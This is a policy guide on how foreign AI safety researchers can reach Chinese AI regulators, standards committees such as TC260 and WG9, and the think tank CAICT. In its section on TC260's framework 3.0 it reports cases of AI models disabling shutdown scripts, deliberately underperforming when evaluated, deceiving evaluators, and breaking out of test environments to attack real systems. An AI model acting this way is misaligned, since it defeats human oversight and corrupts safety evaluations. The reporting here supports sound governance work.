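# How foreign AI safety researchers can reach China's AI policymakers

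## Who makes AI policy in China, and where do outside advisers come in?

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) with binding rules, each covering one type of use. Rules on recommendation algorithms came in 2021, on synthetic images and video in 2022, on chatbots and other generative systems in 2023, and on labels for AI-made content in 2025. Party and state agencies write the rules after long consultation with Chinese academics, companies and think tanks. Foreign specialists in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have a stake in these rules because Chinese developers now build models close to the best in the world. But the officials who write them rarely deal with foreigners. Most contact goes through standards committees, think tanks, university institutes and state-backed laboratories, which are a step or two removed from those officials.

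China has no single law that brings its AI rules together. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing one. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the government then put the law off and kept adjusting its existing rules. At a briefing in November 2026, an official of China's economic planning agency announced faster work on laws covering AI from development to use, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS (*중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*).

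### The agencies and the party bodies above them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, has written and enforced most of the binding AI rules. Its central mission since its founding in 2014 has been to control online content, which led it to regulate AI, starting with algorithmic news feeds and deepfake videos. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, has spent several years tracing how the rules came about. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he described the CAC as a hub that writes the draft, borrows experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and brings those ministries in as co-signers at the end.

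The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, came to AI policy later. Before 2023, its AI work was mostly building computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan reports this in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide he wrote after the US-China summit of May 2026, but he concedes that nobody made the role public and that he cannot say how well it works. There is some firmer evidence of the NDRC's importance in AI policy. It signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of standing in the Chinese bureaucracy. It also runs the government's AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy.

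The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In August 2026, a MIIT vice minister announced that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising several cities to carry out ethics reviews (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). The figure covers the whole industry and doesn't show how many of the standards concern safety.

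The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy in the early years. It was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees issued the first ethical principles. It did not sign the 2021 or 2022 rules, and when its project for mandatory ethics reviews became a regulation in 2025, MIIT took the lead. Sheehan now sees it as a funder of big projects and an adviser to the top leadership on where the science is going. It still has some part in rule-making, and in October 2026 it joined the Ministry of Commerce in proposing export controls on several kinds of AI technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) discusses the proposal.

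The Foreign Ministry handles AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates this work, and the department's head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry is the most natural official contact for a foreigner, but it is far removed from drafting AI policy. It signed none of the ten AI governance documents that Sheehan listed in 2023.

Party commissions, groups of senior leaders who set the line for a field of policy, sit above the ministries. Each has an office for its daily business, and in two cases that office is one of the agencies already mentioned. The CAC serves the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, formerly chaired by Xi Jinping and now by his chief of staff, Cai Qi. Since 2023 the science ministry has served the Central Science and Technology Commission, which is led by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier. The NDRC has more ties, but they are looser. He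 Lifeng, who once ran the NDRC, now heads the office of the party's economic commission, and Ding oversees the NDRC from the State Council. Sheehan says he does not know what these overlapping ties mean in practice. In general, he thinks the commissions give direction and approval while the agencies below them decide what a rule requires.

### How a rule is made

Sheehan pictures the process as a funnel with four layers. An event creates a problem, and the outlook of Xi and the party determines how that problem is understood. Scholars, companies and journalists then argue over remedies in what he calls the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracies turn some of those remedies into policy text. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. In 2023, Sheehan found no sign that Xi managed the details of AI rules. State media did not credit him with directing them, as they often do in other fields,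 and many provisions originated with think tanks or academics.

The rules on recommendation algorithms illustrate the full sequence. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) follows them back to a campaign in the party press against Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose the headlines. The campaign peaked in September 2017. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that CAICT manages, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with companies and academics and drafted a voluntary pledge. By 2020 its draft requirements had become a certificate that news apps could apply for. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee added recommendation algorithms to its list of things to regulate, and the CAC began writing the rules over the following months.

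The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has power over content but rather thin expertise in AI, so it consults outside experts. More than a hundred may advise on a single regulation. Some offer general ideas, while others write parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The choice of experts depends on which of the CAC's dozen or so bureaus leads, because each bureau chief has their own network. The final text does not name the lead bureau, but the published draft includes details of where to send comments. Sheehan used these details to attribute the 2021 and 2022 rules to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, and the generative AI draft to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. A foreigner looking for the right Chinese adviser can use the same method.

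The draft goes first to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes it for comment, revises it, sends it to the ministries again and issues the final version. For the rules on recommendation algorithms, the CAC alone issued the public draft on 27 August 2021. Three more agencies, including the market regulator, joined it in signing the final text on 31 December, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The final text added a clause against monopolistic uses of algorithms, most likely at the market regulator's request.

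Outsiders got their ideas into these texts by several routes. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of delivery apps whose algorithms drove couriers to run red lights. It drew on the work of Chinese sociologists, who had drawn on that of American ones. The rules later included an article protecting workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, and advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the magazine piece had prompted it. The technology company Tencent feared that regulators would stifle a new line of business, and in May 2020 its research institute proposed calling deepfakes by a milder term, "deep synthesis". The CAC used that term in the title of the 2022 rules. During the consultations on recommendation algorithms, one expert mentioned New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The directory resembles the public part of China's algorithm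 registry, a database in which developers must file details of their systems.

In each case, the foreign material reached the CAC through a Chinese intermediary. The American sociologists' work came through Chinese colleagues and a magazine, and the New York directory came through an expert the CAC had chosen to consult. Sheehan's evidence is good for the courier case, where people involved confirmed the link, but weaker for the New York directory, which he says only may have been an inspiration. A Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for an algorithm registry as early as 2016.

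A regulation can still change after its draft is published. The generative AI draft of April 2023 required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, a standard that no maker of a large language model could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The July 2023 version adopted many of the suggestions. But I would not read this as proof that comments usually influence the final rules.

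The economy was weak that year and the leadership feared falling further behind the United States, so it already had reason to want what the critics were asking for.

The public sometimes has little time to comment on draft rules. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, published twelve proposed measures on the use of data for AI, including model training, according to 高's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). Comments closed on 6 December. Kangxin, a law firm, reports in *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) that they had to be sent by email with a name, an organisation and contact details. Kangxin mentions no nationality requirement, but ten days is short for anyone who first needs a translation. The export-control proposal of October 2026 allowed a month for comments, but ChinaTalk points out that exporters had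 to begin registering the listed technologies immediately.

Technical standards written after a rule is issued set much of what it requires in practice. After the generative AI rules took effect, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC, wrote the tests that a model should pass. Regulators meanwhile began accepting registry filings only for models that passed, which made the filing system close to a licensing system. An adviser who missed the chance to influence the regulation may therefore still have a say in the tests.

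### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators of TC260's generative AI standard have to choose one for its title, and English readers can't tell from either word what the standard's tests measure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title as "Basic Safety Requirements", while Singer and Sheehan call it "Basic Security Requirements".

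Much of China's AI regulation is political control of content. According to Sheehan's summary, the October 2023 draft allowed less than 4 percent objectionable material in any training dataset and required acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, on subjects including ideology and politics. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, a scholarly article on the 2023 rules, likewise puts "information content safety and security" foremost among the risks they address.

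The same committee uses the same word for frontier risks, the severe dangers of the most advanced systems. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 covers AI that makes biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and the loss of human control over advanced AI. A second version, in 2025, discussed extreme risks at length. Mills (2026) reports a third version from September 2026 in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, but this is an article on a trade news site, and the claim needs confirmation from an official text.

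The balance between the two meanings of *anquan* has shifted. Singer and Sheehan date the change to the years after ChatGPT, when senior academics close to the government began to speak of catastrophic risks. The older meaning is still in use, and a single set of tests can cover both. A foreign researcher who hears that an institute works on *anquan* therefore needs to read the list of what it tests to know what kind of work it does.

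### Measuring access and influence

Access means what a foreigner may do at a given body. The easiest form is commenting on a draft, which requires an email address but no invitation. Attending or speaking at a meeting depends on the host. Co-authoring a paper or report is more useful because it puts the foreigner's words in a document that Chinese officials may read. Holding a post or membership usually brings a foreigner closest to the body's work, but an honorary title can bring less contact than a joint paper. It also matters whether foreigners have done these things at that body before, since it may permit forms of access that no foreigner has used.

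Formal authority, the power to issue or enforce a rule, is easy to check, but it doesn't identify everyone who shapes policy. The experts who wrote passages of the CAC's regulations had no formal authority, and the NDRC seems to have coordinated AI policy for years without a public mandate. Influence is harder to observe, but five signs of it are worth collecting.

A reporting line shows which ministry or commission a body answers to. Sheehan cautions that some lines on his own charts represent control that exists only on paper, and others represent control that exists in practice but not on paper. A body may also do important work for an agency other than its parent ministry. CAICT belongs to MIIT, but did some of its most consequential work on AI rules for the CAC.

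Shared staff are a third sign, but relying on it risks counting the same influence twice. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, includes people with real influence on policy, such as the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, but they had that influence before the association existed. Sheehan finds it unclear whether the association adds any influence of its own.

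Wording that passes from a think tank's report into an official text is sometimes the best evidence of influence, but the same phrase can have several sources, as the algorithm registry may have had, and its route is often unknown. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent pressed regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" or they simply picked it up. It is also unclear whether Tencent benefited, since its report had applied the term to many kinds of AI-made content and the rules ended up with the same broad scope. Wording can also be dropped later. An early draft of TC260's generative AI document mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI, but the first draft of the national standard that grew out of that document did not.

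Attention from leaders, such as a briefing, a visit or a phrase in a speech, comes last. It can prompt action, but the action may be slow to follow. In July 2024 a meeting of the party's senior officials called for a system of AI safety supervision, but Singer and Sheehan note that months passed without a clear sign of a corresponding government-connected institution. Leaders may also invite a scientist because they want faster AI development, in which case the invitation isn't evidence of interest in the scientist's safety work.

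### Two earlier maps

In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of the Chinese bodies that most resembled an AI safety institute (AISI). An AISI is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems or studies their risks. The United States and Britain had set up theirs in late 2023, but China had none.

The reviewers read selected English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including Sheehan's Carnegie papers and the publications of Concordia AI, an organisation that reports on AI safety in China. They also searched Google and Sogou in Chinese, pairing the term for AI safety with words for testing, standards and international cooperation, and repeated these searches on Chinese government websites. To qualify, a body had to perform at least one of the three core functions of an AISI, which are technical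 research (including testing), standards and cooperation. If this was a sideline for the body, the reviewers wanted more than one piece of evidence. The body also had to be part of the government or have close ties to it, which ruled out most university groups and companies. The reviewers identified five bodies as the most promising.

| Body | Recommended topic | AISI functions found |
|---|---|---|
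| CAICT | Testing of AI systems | Research, standards, cooperation |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Technical research and testing; international cooperation | Research, standards, cooperation |
| TC260 | Standards | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Cooperation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | International cooperation | Research, standards, cooperation |

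The table omits the CAC because its central role in censorship led the reviewers to judge it an undesirable partner, especially where contact might pass on technology with both military and civilian uses. Yet they thought the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked an AI model on safety grounds. The table also omits Peng Cheng Lab, a state research institute that does some safety work, because of its links to the military.

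The review is now out of date, since it predates both CnAISDA and WG9, the working group on AI safety standards that TC260 announced in March 2026. Its method also favours bodies that publish, because it relied on searches of open sources, and a body can publish a great deal without anyone in power reading it. The reviewers favoured government-linked bodies because they expected them to have more influence on policy, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure that influence.

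In his 2026 guide, written with the planned US-China government dialogue in mind, Sheehan recommends that American officials talk to the CAC and the bodies under it about mandatory testing of frontier models, the NDRC about overall AI policy, the science ministry about the long-run direction of the science, MIIT about industrial uses, and the Foreign Ministry about multilateral questions. He labels parts of the guide informed speculation, since turf wars inside the Chinese system are hard to follow from abroad. The 2024 reviewers used Sheehan's earlier papers to find their candidates, so agreement between their findings and his guide is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent searches.

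They disagree about the CAC. Sheehan writes that the people best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power in the system, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to engage. The CAC fits this pattern. It has a direct line to Xi's chief of staff and makes the final decision on which chatbots reach the public, but as far as Sheehan knows, it has little practice in discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials.

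Sheehan's claim is one observer's generalisation about officials and Americans. Standards committees, think tanks and laboratories are a different sort of contact, and a researcher from Singapore or Britain may be received differently. There are also hints that powerful people want to be heard abroad. At the November 2026 briefing, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng called on countries to work together on AI safety and share information about vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report. But a public appeal is easy to make, so better evidence against the claim would be a body that lets foreigners do more than attend and whose advice can be traced into a rule or standard.

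## Can foreigners take part in TC260, the committee that writes AI safety standards?

Anyone can comment on TC260's published drafts, but only organisations registered in China can join the working group that writes its AI safety standards. Foreign researchers without a Chinese employer or partner can also work through the international standards bodies to which China belongs. TC260 has more influence over AI safety practice in China than most bodies a foreigner could approach, because regulators use its tests to decide which chatbots may be released to the public.

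### The CAC's part in TC260's work

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which runs the national standards system, and its secretariat is in an institute under MIIT. On AI, however, it takes direction from the CAC. The committee released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It did the work under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website that came from the CAC's own WeChat account. The drafting bodies included the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies.

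Staff of the same two bodies explained the framework to the public in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report carried on the state radio website. One was Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the support centre. TC260's January 2026 draft practice guide on the safe use of AI applications lists a Wang Zhiwei among its fifty or so individual drafters and the support centre among its drafting organisations, so this is probably the same person. A technical comment sent to TC260 may therefore reach someone who works for the regulator.

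Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, explains the arrangement by saying that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law after the generative AI rules, and that yearly updates of the framework maintained its influence with less effort. This is plausible, since TC260 has produced three versions in two years and no regulation moves that fast. But the CAC has also kept making policy by other means. In May 2026, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

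### What force the documents have

A foreigner deciding where to spend effort needs to know which of TC260's texts companies have to follow.

| Type of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | TC260 | Guidance; sets the direction for later standards | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 |
| Technical document | TC260 | None by itself, though regulators may rely on it | Generative AI security requirements, February 2024 |
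| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Advice | AI emergency response, September 2025 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a law or regulator relies on it | Generative AI security requirements, April 2025 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding | Labels for AI-generated content, 2025 |

*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note on the first version by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the framework as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users. TC260's practice guides are also non-binding, but it can produce them quickly. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, spread rapidly through China. MIIT warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team did the same in mid-March.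 By the time Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* came out that spring, TC260 had drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw.

The emergency response guide of 22 September 2025 gives detailed advice of this kind. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, it sorts incidents into three types (harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks) and four levels of severity, based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. It advises companies to form response teams, run drills, monitor their systems and report significant incidents to regulators. The guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks and does not cover loss of control, but Concordia AI thinks the same reporting channels could later be used for frontier risks.

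A mandatory standard on AI agents would carry much more weight. China has begun drafting one, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story from September 2026. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, told Reuters that it would be the world's first of its kind. TC260 included agent safety in the priorities it published in April 2026, so the committee is probably doing the drafting.

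### The generative AI standard, from first draft to final text

The history of one standard shows how a concern about frontier risks can appear in a TC260 text and later be removed. The generative AI rules of July 2023 required many providers to assess the security of their services but did not say what counted as passing. On 11 October 2023 TC260 published draft tests and allowed two weeks for comments. It issued the final technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The document had no legal force, but it became part of a legal procedure because providers were to submit the results of its assessment with their registry filing.

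To pass the assessment, a provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, with political content listed first. Testers sampled at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of legitimate questions, many of them about Chinese politics, history and culture. This limit stopped providers from passing by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

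The general provisions of the same document asked providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the document set no test or threshold for these risks, so a provider could meet every numerical requirement without checking for any of them.

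On 23 May 2024 TC260 published a draft that would turn the document into a national standard, and took comments until 22 July. The draft left out the passage on long-term risks, for reasons that are unclear. The drafters may have thought the risks too remote for a standard aimed at chatbots already on the market. They may also have cut the passage because it only appealed for vigilance, and a standard consists of requirements that a tester can check. The second explanation fits with the first version of the framework, which covered the same risks in September 2024. However, the framework is voluntary, whereas regulators applied the document that originally contained the passage.

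The final version was published on 25 April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, and took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, the model and the provider's safeguards, but includes no test for whether a model helps with weapons or for loss of control. The process took eighteen months and included two public comment periods. A foreign researcher who wanted the passage on long-term risks restored had sixty days in the summer of 2024 to request it, ideally by submitting a proposed test as well.

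### Frontier risks in the three versions of the framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. The framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) highlights the framework's warning that AI might become autonomous and try to seize control from humans. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China's framework recognises that advanced AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* judged the first version's treatment of frontier risks substantial.

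Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. SESEC is a European project that posts a standards expert in China and reports on Chinese standards in English. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the document about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. They read it as a statement of what technical experts and policy advisers in China believe, which is fair because it has so little legal force.

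TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further on frontier risks than you might expect from a standards committee. Its preface says AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems speed up their own development, and questions whether people will be able to foresee and control the pace and direction. The opening principles call for research into agreed rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and one of the five is about preventing loss of control.

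The section on model risks covers systems that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A text box gives cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others noticed they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model repository Hugging Face, which the Reuters story also mentions. Research and incident reports published abroad can evidently reach the people who draft these texts.

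A commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews compares the three versions, drawing on an explanation by Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law. According to Wen, the second version added knock-on effects on jobs and ethics, and the third turned to agents and robots that act in the world. TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write the third version. The new material includes five levels of risk and an appendix on agents. Under the appendix, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw the agent's credentials when the agent is no longer used.

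The same framework covers risks that few foreign researchers would consider part of AI safety. According to OhmyNews, these include "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity, and illegal information that threatens ideological security. The framework also counts the loss of chips and software through other countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI. A foreigner who agrees with TC260 about models that resist shutdown may therefore end up endorsing much else by joining a statement on the whole framework.

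It is less certain how much of this reaches the standards that companies must meet. So far, the documents with the least legal force have had the strongest content on frontier risks. In January 2025 TC260 published a plan of the standards needed to carry out the first framework, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that such plans included frontier risks. But the generative AI standard of April 2025 has no tests for them, and the emergency response guide, published a week after version 2.0 of the framework, barely covers them.

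Agents may be the exception, because the May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by agents. If the mandatory standard includes tests of that ability, one of the framework's main concerns will have become binding. The framework also has some standing outside the standards world. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers. This is evidence of official approval, but it doesn't commit a regulator to anything.

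### WG9 and its leaders

TC260 used to handle AI mainly in a special group for emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate working group, WG9, to study the state of AI safety standards, propose a system of standards and write them.

Zhou Bowen chairs the working group. He directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that does its own research on frontier risks. The four vice-chairs are Wei Kai of CAICT, which runs AI safety tests for MIIT; Zhang Zhen of the national cybersecurity emergency team; Sheng Xiaobao of a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security; and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western analysts widely regard as part of the Ministry of State Security. Foreign researchers who would be comfortable at a seminar with Zhou's laboratory would find a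 different kind of audience in the working group, where one vice-chair comes from the police and another, in all likelihood, from the intelligence service.

At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for stronger international cooperation. He suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. This suggestion from the chair is the clearest opening for foreigners in WG9's short record. Chinese testers would have to agree with a foreign laboratory on what to measure and how before they could accept its results.

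The priorities that TC260 published on 4 April are closer to the regulator's daily business:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI imitates a person
- agent safety
- guardrails, the controls that block unsafe inputs and outputs
- data security and personal information

None of the six topics is dedicated to frontier risks, though work on agents and guardrails can address them. Concordia AI expected WG9 to revise the 2025 standards plan early on, because TC260 had updated the framework without updating the plan. A revised plan would show whether the working group intends to write tests for the dangers Zhou mentioned.

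The group has grown quickly. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations came to its plenary in May 2026. It held its third plenary on 18 July at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where members discussed national standards and safety rules for particular industries. According to a report reposted on Sina News a week later, safety standards in six fields would soon open for public comment.

A plenary of that size can discuss and vote, but smaller teams write the drafts. The January practice guide names 22 drafting organisations, including CAC and MIIT bodies, two state banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. All 22 are Chinese, though the list ends with "etc." and may be incomplete. A member that wants to affect the wording needs a place on one of these teams, which a seat at the plenary doesn't guarantee.

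### Who can join

Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) summarises the entry conditions in the call for members. An applicant must be a company, university, research institute or other body that is registered in China and has legal personality, meaning it can hold rights and duties in its own name. It must accept TC260's rules, and its business must relate to the group's technical field. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) also describes the recruits as member organisations.

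Individuals therefore can't apply, whether foreign or Chinese, but a foreigner might be able to represent a member as its employee. SESEC reports that another Chinese committee's working group, on AI chips, wants experts who hold posts in bodies registered in China, so eligibility there depends on the employer. If WG9 takes the same view, a foreign professor employed full-time by a Chinese university could in principle attend on its behalf. The university would still have to choose a foreigner over its Chinese staff for a committee whose leaders include security officials, which seems unlikely for sensitive topics.

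A foreign university doesn't qualify because it is registered abroad. A visiting fellowship or a research agreement with a Chinese member doesn't change that, though the Chinese member may bring the foreigner's ideas to a drafting team. Joint-venture universities are a borderline case. NYU Shanghai, for instance, has a foreign parent but is a Chinese legal person, so it seems to meet the registration condition. A foreign charity's representative office in Beijing doesn't meet it, because such offices aren't legal persons under Chinese law.

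The Chinese subsidiary of a foreign company has the best case for taking part. A subsidiary set up as a limited company in China is a Chinese legal person, whoever owns it, while a branch is not. China's Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-invested companies equal participation in standard-setting, and its implementing regulations allow them to propose standards and take on drafting work. In 2016 TC260 let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM take part in drafting cybersecurity standards, according to press reports at the time. That was before AI safety was on the committee's agenda, and it is unclear whether any foreign-owned firm now belongs to WG9.

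The rule favours foreign companies that sell products in China, but much of the foreign expertise on frontier risks is in universities, charities, government institutes and developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not offer their models there. A safety researcher at Microsoft might find a colleague in China who could join, while one at a British university would have to persuade a Chinese member to raise their concerns.

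Such a partner may also be able to work through industry associations. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that associations can bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which an association issues for voluntary use. Tang said some of these could become industry or national standards. A method that has already worked in a group standard should be easier to defend in a TC260 drafting team than a proposal from abroad.

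### Commenting from abroad

TC260 posts its drafts online with a comment deadline and a contact address. Drafts of national standards must normally stay open for comment for at least 60 days, while practice guides often get about two weeks. The drafts are in Chinese, and useful comments should be too. SESEC's English reports help foreigners find out about drafts, but a summary isn't enough for commenting on particular clauses. The framework is easier to read because TC260 publishes version 3.0 with a full English text in the same file.

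There is no well-documented case of a foreign comment changing a TC260 standard on AI safety, though such comments may be welcome in principle. Drafters compile a table of the comments they receive and their responses, and a draft sometimes comes with the table from an earlier round. These tables are the best place to look for proof that a foreign comment led to a change. A change that merely matches a foreign suggestion is weaker evidence, since a Chinese company may have asked for the same thing.

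A comment is more likely to succeed if it solves a problem the drafters already acknowledge. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A foreign researcher could offer a test procedure for guardrails, with its error rates and replacement wording for the relevant clause. Drafters can't write a general plea to take extinction risk seriously into a standard.

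The mandatory standard on agents may give foreigners another way to comment. World Trade Organization rules require members to announce technical regulations that could significantly affect trade and that depart from international standards, and to let other members comment before adopting them. If China announces the agent standard this way, foreign governments can respond officially, and researchers could send their points to their own trade ministry. The process would be slow and formal, but China would have to take the comments into account.

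### Rival committees and the international route

Other Chinese committees also work on AI standards. TC28/SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national committee on information technology, writes general standards on topics such as terminology, data and the management of AI systems. It is the Chinese counterpart of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. MIIT has its own AI standards committee, with its secretariat at CAICT. Under its founding plan, the MIIT committee's remit runs from datasets and hardware to large models, and includes risk identification, safety governance, ethics and data security. Its members are to come from companies, research institutes, universities, associations and third-party bodies.

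MIIT's committee and TC260 overlap on safety but answer to different ministries. The state has tried to coordinate their work through joint plans. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with the CAC's party office and other agencies, covers standards for AI technology and its industrial uses. A foreigner who wants to influence how a factory or a hospital uses AI may do better with MIIT's committee. TC260 matters more for tests that decide whether a chatbot can be offered to the public, because the CAC controls the filing.

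The international committee, SC 42, is the only place where foreigners have the right to sit in the same drafting group as Chinese experts. A researcher joins through their country's standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, which can nominate them to an SC 42 working group. The experts write the draft together, and each participating country then has one vote on it. China may later adopt the finished standard, as it did in 2024 when it made ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, a recommended national standard. TC260's international counterpart is SC 27, the committee on information security, which suits researchers who work on attacks against AI systems.

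China is active in these bodies. It leads work on 78 international AI standards, in key fields including data governance and human-computer interaction, according to 南方网's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). The count doesn't show how many deal with safety. Framework 3.0 also calls for countries to align their technical standards, and WG9's chair wants to explore mutual recognition of test results.

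The drawback is that an international standard usually takes several years, and China can adopt it with changes or not at all. Frontier models change within months, so a detailed test for a particular model would be out of date before members voted on it. Definitions, reporting formats and rules for documenting an evaluation last longer, and Chinese and foreign testers would need to agree on them before they could accept each other's results.

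## How much does CAICT shape policy, and will it work with foreigners?

CAICT has considerable influence over how Chinese companies test their AI models and less direct influence over binding rules. Its researchers follow foreign work on AI safety closely, and it has run at least one joint project with an organisation focused on frontier risks. But it runs its tests mainly for Chinese companies, and no foreign institute appears to have helped design any of them.

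### The think tank and its industry alliance

CAICT is part of MIIT and studies a wide range of technology for the ministry. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT's experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current issues. CAICT has also tested AI products for outside companies since 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. Much of this testing has little to do with safety. For example, CAICT's first tests of AI agents measured how well the agents planned and used tools.

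CAICT reaches companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which it manages. *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study published by Georgetown University's CSET, found that the alliance had more than 500 members, most of them large companies that did not specialise in AI. The government uses the alliance to bring companies, universities and local governments together. According to the study, it sometimes also uses the alliance to choose which companies get subsidies. A company may therefore want good relations with the alliance for reasons unrelated to safety.

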